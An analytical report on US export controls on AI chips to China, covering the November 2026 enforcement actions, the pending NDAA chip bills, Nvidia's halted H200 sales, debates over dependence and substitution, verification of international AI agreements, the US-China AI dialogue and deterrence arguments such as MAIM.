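Chinese companies have still obtained a lot of American compute. McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that this happened because Washington mostly didn't try to stop them. The Trump administration had not been enforcing the anti-smuggling rules it inherited. It had no rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, a practice that ChinaTalk estimates supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. It also wasn't applying the Biden-era rule meant to keep Chinese designers from having TSMC make their accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security acted on all three in November 2026.

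*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department denies departing from proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, weeks after The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing rejects the claim.

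Supporters of control object at least as strongly to lawful sales. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips let China buy nearly 900,000 of them, which Khawam compares with an expected Chinese output of about half that in 2026. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. The department had asked exporters to certify that their customers would keep the chips from the Chinese military. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS doubted that anyone could verify this once the chips were in China. McGuire went further, arguing that no enforceable policy could allow such sales and still protect national security.

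### The four bills

On 12 November 2026 the chairmen of the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence called on Congress to put four bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. They cited Megaspeed as the reason to act quickly in House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). An older reason supporters want statutes is that the Commerce Department can withdraw its own rules, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule, but only Congress can repeal a law.

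The AI OVERWATCH Act would take the decision on the best chips away from the president. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January, the Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to sell China a chip more powerful than the H200, or a new chip designed to fall just under that limit. For the H200 itself, the department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a sale, and Congress could then pass a resolution to stop it. The drafters copied this procedure from the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, Khawam notes, and have never blocked a sale with one, so the outright ban matters much more than the review.

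Negotiators have since revised the bill to also cover remote access by Chinese companies, partly using language the White House supplied. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, while Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that it would last at least 18 months.

The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by making the Commerce Department require that advanced chips sent abroad carry some means of tracking their location or monitoring inventory. One proposed method is to time a signal between the chip and a server at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has nevertheless said it will require some overseas cloud companies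 to run software that can locate its processors.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which covers chipmaking tools, would put the most pressure on allies. The text introduced in April would give the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese factories that matter most. Toolmaking countries would have 150 days to match American controls, with one possible 90-day extension. If a country didn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend US jurisdiction to its companies' tools through the foreign direct product rule. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, if ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron went on servicing restricted tools, Washington could fine them, seize assets or cut them off from American technology.

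The bill covers every plant run by five Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT. Its sponsors want to stop the companies from buying machines for older factories and then moving them to advanced ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains. The earlier text would have barred toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but they won a concession late in the negotiations that would let them do so with American permission.

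The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control who uses advanced chips through cloud services, as it already controls who receives the chips. The House had passed the bill by mid-November but the Senate had not, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

The Senate's version of the defence bill already contained the other three bills, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed to enter the final text. Congress still had to pass that text, as it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Trump had to sign it. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed at the stage these bills have now passed. The Remote Access Security Act isn't among the three, though the revised AI OVERWATCH Act and the November rule partly overlap with it.

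### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitution

Critics say that controls hasten what they are meant to prevent. Weeks before the October 2022 rule, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned that limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American firms without doing much to stop Chinese innovation. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) grants that controls delay China but argues that they can't secure lasting American leadership. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) draws on its writer's 1998 vote, as a congressman, to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators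 in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year before.

However, China was pursuing chip self-sufficiency before the controls. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components by 2025. Officials raised a second, larger chip fund in 2019, but that is weaker evidence because Washington had by then acted against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei.

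Beijing also kept protecting its chipmakers when American chips were available. After Trump allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy them. When he approved the H200 that December, it told them to pause their orders, and later it reportedly required them to buy domestic chips alongside any imports. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* similarly argues, against Nvidia, that China is already dependent on American chips, as the smuggling shows, and is still spending heavily to replace them.

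These replies show that the controls did not create China's policy, but the controls may still have affected its pace. Before 2022 a subsidised Chinese accelerator had to compete with Nvidia's best, and few companies would have chosen it. The ban gave Huawei customers. The number is hard to estimate because Beijing also instructs buyers to choose Chinese chips, and the largest of its chip funds, about 344 billion yuan, came in 2024.

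Brown's work suggests a stronger answer, which is that a ban on chips raises demand for Huawei's products, while a ban on tools limits how many Huawei can supply. China has been importing about 90 immersion DUV machines a year, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of that type, and the model it can still buy is good enough to make Huawei's accelerators. Brown thinks China will not make comparable machines in useful numbers until into the 2030s. If so, the ChinaFile piece was wrong that the older equipment mattered little, and controlling chips but not tools is the worst combination.

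The satellite precedent still counts against the part of the MATCH Act that reaches foreign items with "more than zero percent" American content. American rules on satellites reached any foreign model with American parts, so foreign manufacturers had a reason to remove every American part. ASML would find its American parts much harder to replace, since it makes its light sources in San Diego, but other toolmakers might be able to replace theirs.

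### Whether leaks can be closed

McGuire himself supplies much of the evidence that leaks are inherent, and a critic could reasonably conclude from it that every fix creates a new gap. He expects the new licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, to push smugglers elsewhere, perhaps to Nepal or Bhutan. The November rule on renting compute doesn't apply inside the United States, so he expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Malaysia to Northern Virginia. The same rule closed a route to TSMC for the second time.

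He replies that the US should stop fixing gaps one country at a time. He wants the government at least to know about, and perhaps be able to veto, any purchase of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips anywhere in the world. Amodei's 2025 essay gives a reason to think this could work. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide ten or a hundred billion, and a million chips are hard to move unnoticed. So the controls can work even if tens of thousands of chips leak, as long as they stop leaks of millions.

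This argument is sound for smuggling but weaker for renting, because a Chinese company can spread its demand across many providers without any chip crossing a border. It also assumes that companies fear being caught. The ChinaTalk discussion compares the chip controls with sanctions on banks. Banks grew much more cautious after the French bank BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for violating sanctions, but no chip company has paid a penalty on that scale. The government that failed to enforce the old rules for well over a year would also enforce the new ones, so if the leaks are lapses of enforcement, the problem is its will to enforce the rules rather than its ability to track chips.

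### What this view predicts for 2027 and 2028

Brown's model gives the firmest forecast. It projects that even if China used every lithography machine it now owns to make AI chips, its output would stay at about a tenth of America's through 2035. If he is right and the tool controls tighten, the United States should still have at least ten times China's compute at the end of 2028.

If Trump signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026, the MATCH Act's 150-day deadline would fall in late May 2027, or late August with the extension. Chinese factories would probably try to stockpile DUV machines in the meantime. At the recent rate of imports, they would get about 37 more by May or 59 by August. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would expire in mid-2028.

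Even if Congress rejected the tool controls, people who hold this view would not expect China to reach parity by 2028. Brown thinks China would need about ten years to get near parity even with continued imports, if it got there at all.

Model quality is a quicker test. If the new limits on renting and smuggling hold, the Chinese laboratories' lag of six to seven months should stop shrinking and probably widen. If Chinese laboratories caught up in 2028 with a tenth of the compute, the problem would be the conversion condition, which tighter enforcement wouldn't fix.

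Brown says his case would fail if China could make as many chips as it wanted with its own supply chain, because compute would then stop being an effective tool for shaping international power. The MATCH Act includes a test that would give early warning of this. It defines a Chinese tool as comparable to the market leader's when chipmakers outside China and other countries of concern would be indifferent between the two or prefer the Chinese one, given their cost, speed, reliability and precision. A TSMC or Samsung order for a Chinese lithography machine would meet that test.

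Two kinds of evidence could weaken McGuire's position. He thinks Beijing's refusal of American chips is "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", so he would have to reconsider if Beijing kept turning down better chips on easy terms. He also opposes licensed sales partly because, he claims, nobody can check where the chips go. That claim would be weaker if the trackers required by the Chip Security Act worked, although they would show only where a chip is, not what its owner is using it for.

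## The case for selling chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and several officials in the Trump administration think the United States should sell China good accelerators, but not the best ones. They argue that Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia have less reason to help Huawei replace it. The administration adopted this policy for the H200 in December 2025. Beijing kept most of the supply out of the country, and Nvidia stopped shipping the chip to China eleven months after the policy was adopted.

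### What Huang, Lutnick and Sacks claim

In *'I take full responsibility'*, his prepared remarks to members of Congress on 1 December 2026, Huang warned that restricting American suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market". Huawei could use that market to grow, develop rival technical standards and then sell abroad, as it did with 5G network equipment. Huang accepted that national security must limit what Nvidia sells, and said that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers.

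Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put the idea more bluntly when he defended sales of the weaker H20 on CNBC in July 2025. He wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology, while withholding Nvidia's better products. David Sacks, who led White House policy on AI when it approved the H200 sales, stressed the effect on Huawei. He and his colleagues argued that advanced American chips discourage Chinese competitors from trying harder to catch up, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump's green light for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire* (2026). When Huawei loses a sale to Nvidia, it has less money for its next design. It also gains less experience, because chipmakers find many of the faults in their chips when customers run thousands of them together for weeks.

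Supporters add that Chinese revenue pays for American research. This is currently the weakest part of their case, because Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, so a chip sold to China mostly replaces one sold to somebody else and adds little to the research budget. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, but Outlook India's *Nvidia Stops H200 Chip Shipments to China After Jensen Huang's Exit* reports that Nvidia expected $130 billion of revenue in a single quarter without selling any data-centre chips to China. When the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule on remote access might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in a year, its finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that the backlog would make up for it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The argument would be stronger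 if demand elsewhere fell.

### How CUDA holds its users

The claim about dependence rests mainly on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Researchers usually write models in a general framework such as PyTorch. The framework passes each operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, to a routine that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for a particular chip. Laboratories that train the largest models also write their own routines to manage memory and move data between thousands of chips.

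Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software is called CANN. A laboratory that moves to it must check that every operation exists there, gives the same numerical results and runs fast enough, and that the whole system can run for weeks without too many failures. Far more engineers know CUDA, so a developer who hits a problem with it can often find someone who has already solved it. Every new user adds to that stock of solutions, so CUDA, like SWIFT, becomes more useful as more people use it. A ban on Nvidia's chips pushes Chinese developers to leave together, which gives a rival platform the users it needs to get started.

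Lock-in is weaker for the biggest buyers, though, because they can spread the cost of moving their software over more chips. If moving cost a hypothetical $100 million, it would add $10,000 per chip for a company buying 10,000 Chinese chips, but $200 per chip for one buying 500,000. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can therefore afford to switch more easily than a university, and they are the customers Huawei most needs.

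Lock-in is also stronger for training a model than for running it (inference). A finished model uses a limited set of operations, so a company can adapt it to a new chip once and then serve millions of users. Training changes constantly and needs many chips to work closely together. In December 2025, sources told Reuters that Chinese accelerators were better suited to inference and could not match the H200 in training (Business Day, *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips*, 2025). In the same article, a manager at a Chinese cloud company said that the training of leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia.

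None of this measures how much of Chinese companies' preference for Nvidia is due to its software. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* says these companies prefer CUDA because it is far better than the domestic alternatives, but adds that the H20 also outperformed most chips that China could make in volume. If hardware is the main reason they buy Nvidia, their dependence will weaken as Huawei's chips improve, even if CUDA remains better than its rivals.

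### From the H200 decision to the halt

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The chip was almost six times as powerful as the H20, the best that China could lawfully buy until then. Trump had considered allowing sales of a weakened Blackwell chip but dropped the idea, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. He said the H200 sales would reduce demand for chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

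Huawei's progress was reportedly one reason for the decision to sell H200 chips to China. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, disputed that reasoning in a letter described in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He argued that Huawei's gains came from a chip whose parts it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and he expected its next chip, made only in Chinese factories, to be worse. If he was right, the administration had treated the result of failed enforcement as evidence of a Chinese technical advance.

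The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describe the main conditions for case-by-case review:

- **Performance:** the chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, just qualifies, and Nvidia's B200 does not. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, which excludes models designed for China.
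- **Volume:** an exporter may send China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. China can therefore get at most a third of the combined total.
- **American supply:** the exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them.
- **Testing:** an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before each shipment.
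- **Buyers:** the exporter must certify that the chips are not for military users, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who will use them remotely.
- **Payment:** chips pass through the United States on their way to China and incur a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive.

The Bureau kept the presumption of denial for the same chips shipped to China from third countries, and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

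Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the proposed licence conditions in early 2026, and its top lawyer, Tim Teter, passed their views to US officials, according to a House committee's summary of his testimony. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of their changes. It also reports that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s that October despite being on an American blacklist. The article does not name the seller, so the university may have bought from a smuggler rather than a licensed customer.

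Supply was slow at first because Nvidia had moved most of its production to newer chips. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock and take orders for new production from the second quarter of 2026. But in the week the rule came out, Chinese customs told its agents that H200s could not enter the country.

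By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the two firms had asked to sell, according to figures in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him calling the quantity "trivial".

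Beijing then began to ration the chips. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and others in July that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. Several large internet companies later got about 10,000 H200s each. Sources told Reuters that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. By late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier.

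Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this covers all licensed Hopper products, so the H200's share is unknown. Even if the whole amount had come from the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would have sold for $4,000 each, far too little for an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

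On 17 November Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang's resignation the week before, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TechCrunch that China had already refused most deliveries, so the halt probably changed less than it seemed to.

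Huang returned on 23 November and kept defending sales to China, but Nvidia tightened its compliance. Its board set up a committee on national security and export controls. In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. He conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

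### Two readings of Beijing's refusal

Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, but that is very weak evidence of whether H200 sales would hold the company back, because almost no H200s had arrived in China.

Supporters of sales can fairly say that Chinese companies wanted the chips, since they asked for far more than Washington approved and some paid triple the old price on the unofficial market. Beijing held the chips back because it feared dependence, which suggests it thought the strategy might work. By May 2025, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in about four years. Huang blames the earlier controls. That month he called them a failure and said they had pushed Beijing to invest aggressively in its own suppliers, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*, a Slovak report.

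Critics conclude that Beijing will not let dependence develop. Matt Pottinger called the idea that sales would discourage Huawei a "fantasy". Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another", and that selling it chips would boost it during the many years this would take. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes him rejecting Lutnick's word, "addicted". Beijing's rationing supports him. By allowing in H200s for training and steering inference to domestic chips, it could get help where Chinese hardware was weakest and still leave Huawei a large market. If the refusal was a negotiating tactic, as Chris McGuire thinks, Beijing might accept many more chips on better terms, and the critics' prediction would be less certain.

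Even without Beijing's rationing, an Nvidia chip would take a sale from Huawei only if Huawei had chips left to sell. Chinese companies are so short of compute that Huawei can probably sell every good accelerator it makes. If so, H200 imports add to China's compute and do Huawei little harm, except perhaps by drawing away some of the effort developers would have put into CANN, Huawei's software platform. Limits on chipmaking tools make this more likely, because they hold down Huawei's output. The administration favours those limits too, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that they were crucial to the American lead. If the limits work, Washington doesn't need chip sales to contain Huawei, so the case for sales is stronger if they fail and Huawei has more chips than customers.

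Sales large enough to hurt Huawei would also shrink the American lead in compute. On Aqib Zakaria's rough estimates, the United States has about 15 times China's compute. The 880,000 chips that Washington approved would cut the ratio to about 10 to 1, and all 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD requested would cut it to between 5 and 6 to 1. In July 2025, Moolenaar suggested a compromise that would let exporters sell chips only slightly better than those China can make in volume. That would limit how much compute each chip adds, but large orders could still add a lot in total.

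### What a clean test would need

A fair test of the dependence argument would require a steady supply of American chips on fixed terms for perhaps two years, long enough for companies to plan around it, and some Chinese buyers who were free to choose between American and Chinese chips. Beijing is unlikely to allow that choice across the whole market, but researchers could compare companies that received H200s with similar ones that did not, provided Beijing hadn't allocated the chips based on which companies were already buying from Huawei.

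If the dependence argument is right, Huawei will struggle to sell its chips where H200s are plentiful, and developers will stop adapting their software to Huawei's chips. The evidence would be unsold Ascend chips or falling prices for them, together with a high proportion of new Chinese training code that runs only on CUDA. If developers keep writing for both platforms, Chinese companies are treating Nvidia as a temporary supplier. Huawei's market share would be a poor measure, because imports can enlarge the market and reduce its share even while it sells every chip it makes.

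The next evidence may come from a product weaker than the H200. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which also run CUDA and can be sold to China under US rules. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, over fourteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the latest quarter. If Beijing lets the cards in, many Chinese developers will stay on Nvidia's software without any H200s, and Huawei's sales for inference should show whether it loses customers as a result.

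## The case for treating the lead as temporary

Supporters of tighter controls and supporters of chip sales disagree about method, but both want the American lead to last. Others doubt that it will last, or that it matters as much as Washington believes. Some of these doubters defend the controls as a way to gain time, which they want governments and AI companies to use for safety work or an agreement with China before the lead runs out. Others think American strategy should never have depended on a lead, either because China would sabotage an attempt to turn one into dominance, or because countries gain more power from using a technology widely than from inventing it first. Those who want to gain time need the chip controls to work for some years, while those who reject the lead as a goal may hardly need them.

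### Buying time

The argument for using the controls to gain time starts from two trends that they can slow but not stop. China will learn to make better chips and tools, and even Nick Brown, who wants tighter tool controls, expects useful numbers of Chinese lithography machines some time in the 2030s. Meanwhile, reaching any given level of AI ability costs less each year, because chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and a co-author, describes two effects of this rising efficiency. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to train a model as good as last year's best. The "performance effect" is that whoever has the most compute can use the same methods to build something better. As a result, the leader keeps reaching new abilities first, and others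 reach them later.

How much later Chinese laboratories reach a given ability depends on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose American laboratories have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A tenfold fall takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 halvings, so a Chinese laboratory would match today's best American model in a little over three years. If the requirement halved every six months, it would take about 20 months. These rates are hypothetical, and copying from American models would shorten the wait. Washington can influence the size of the compute gap but not how fast the requirement halves.

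Heim, who later worked on chip controls at RAND, argued in a May 2025 commentary there that Chinese models were closing the gap and that the more important American advantage was total compute. Total compute limits how many users and AI agents a country's companies can serve and how many experiments they can run. On that view, controls can limit how widely China uses a very good model, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from building one.

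If the lead is going to shrink, the people who have it should use it before it does. A company that finds its new model can break into common software has some months to get the software fixed before others have a similar model. Governments could use the same months to write rules and train inspectors. Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier is the best-known plan of this kind.

No company has to use the lead to slow down on any particular day, so companies can all keep saying they will slow down later, when their models are more dangerous, until the lead is gone. A rule fixed in advance would help, which is a good reason for Amodei to want his 60-to-90-day wait written into law.

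People who would rather maintain the lead reply that it has no fixed end date. If Brown's projection is right, a government that slows its own companies now may be giving up a lead it could have kept. This argument is stronger for chips than for models, because the gap in model quality could close even if the gap in chip output stayed as wide as Brown projects, and safety work depends on the gap in model quality.

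### What a deal with China would need

An agreement to limit AI development won't achieve much unless each side can check that the other is complying. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Heim and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They warn that engineers haven't yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

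Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) shows how a method based on chips might work. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the snapshots and ask the owner for training records that account for them. They wouldn't need to check many chips. If a secret training run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

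But inspectors can only sample from chips they know about, which gives supporters of control their best reply. While Nvidia designs most of the world's accelerators and TSMC makes them, the two companies' records can supply most of the list of chips to inspect. Once Chinese factories make China's accelerators, inspectors will depend on Beijing for that list. A negotiated limit is therefore easier to verify while the chokepoints remain. The list already has gaps, since Huawei sells its own accelerators in China and smuggled chips aren't accurately reported. Someone who accepts this reply should want both tight controls now and an early deal, but many supporters of control want only the controls.

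Control also gives Washington something to trade, though perhaps less than it seems. Beijing has turned away most of the H200s it could have had. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for them. Beijing would probably value lithography machines more, but they would help China make chips that inspectors couldn't count. By trading them, Washington would give up the control that made the agreement verifiable.

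Of the five conditions, the time-buying view does not depend on supply holding indefinitely, but it does require supply and alliance to hold long enough to get something done. It depends on tracking more than the other views do, because chips that smugglers hide from American officials would also be hidden from inspectors. It also depends on conversion, because companies would gain no time from a lead in chips that did not produce a lead in models. Resolve becomes harder, because Washington would have to enforce its rules against commercial pressure for years and then be willing to relax some of them at the right moment.

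### The US-China AI dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but not yet about limits. Their first AI dialogue under the current trade talks took place in September 2026, during the eighth round, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. Beijing calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

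An incident channel is harder to set up than a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at a consultancy, told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher bar, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The channel is meant to solve a problem described by Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If an American company's agents accidentally got into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that it wasn't under attack.

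On 10 November, Bessent added to the agenda an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, which he expected the two sides to carry out, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so tighter controls did not stop the talks in this case.

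The main result of that meeting was an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. The public knows of it mainly because Bessent described it on television the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the talks mention it. In Xinhua's account, as reported by UDN, Xi said only that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with the new understanding or which operations count as major. Monitoring would be difficult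 anyway, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is still technically involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Still, the announcement was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

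Neither government has announced any limit on compute use or any inspections of data centres. An incident channel would be just as useful if the two countries were level, so it needs none of the five conditions. A limit on training is different because the size of the lead affects both sides. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in being ahead gave him more room to approve talks, though he thought an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire said that China was close enough behind to believe it could catch up, and that September's modest results might be nearly the most the relationship could support. Both could be right, because a lead that makes Washington more willing to talk could also give Beijing a reason to reject a freeze.

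### Why a bid for monopoly might provoke sabotage

A large enough lead would be dangerous to have, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They consider a hypothetical American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before China can. If the project lost control of its AI, China might not survive, and if it kept control, the United States could overpower China. Either way, Beijing would do better to damage the project than to wait. They conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

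Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would sabotage a state's attempt at an AI monopoly. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with spying, then covertly corrupt training runs, then openly attack power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. If each government expects this, neither tries for a monopoly. They recommend building data centres away from cities and making the sequence explicit, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war.

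The historical precedents for this argument are mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later wrecked Iranian centrifuges, but in both cases the target was much weaker than the attacker. John F. Kennedy's administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, despite being very worried about a Chinese bomb. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be far riskier.

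An advance in AI is also harder to recognise than a nuclear test, because AI improves gradually and even its developers disagree about how capable a model is. A government might act too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but identifies further problems with it. Deterrence would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good, and it risks military escalation. If companies made their data centres very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

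Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion about racing without relying on sabotage. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), they argue that the usual assumptions behind a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive, also make the race extremely dangerous. A government that expects to lose has a reason to start a war, and one that expects to win narrowly has a reason to skimp on safety, which could cause it to lose control of what it builds. Even a country that won while avoiding both outcomes, they add, would leave a few people with enough power to threaten its democracy.

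They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to. The table gives made-up values of each outcome for the United States, and only their order matters.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4 | 0 |
| US races | 3 | 1 |

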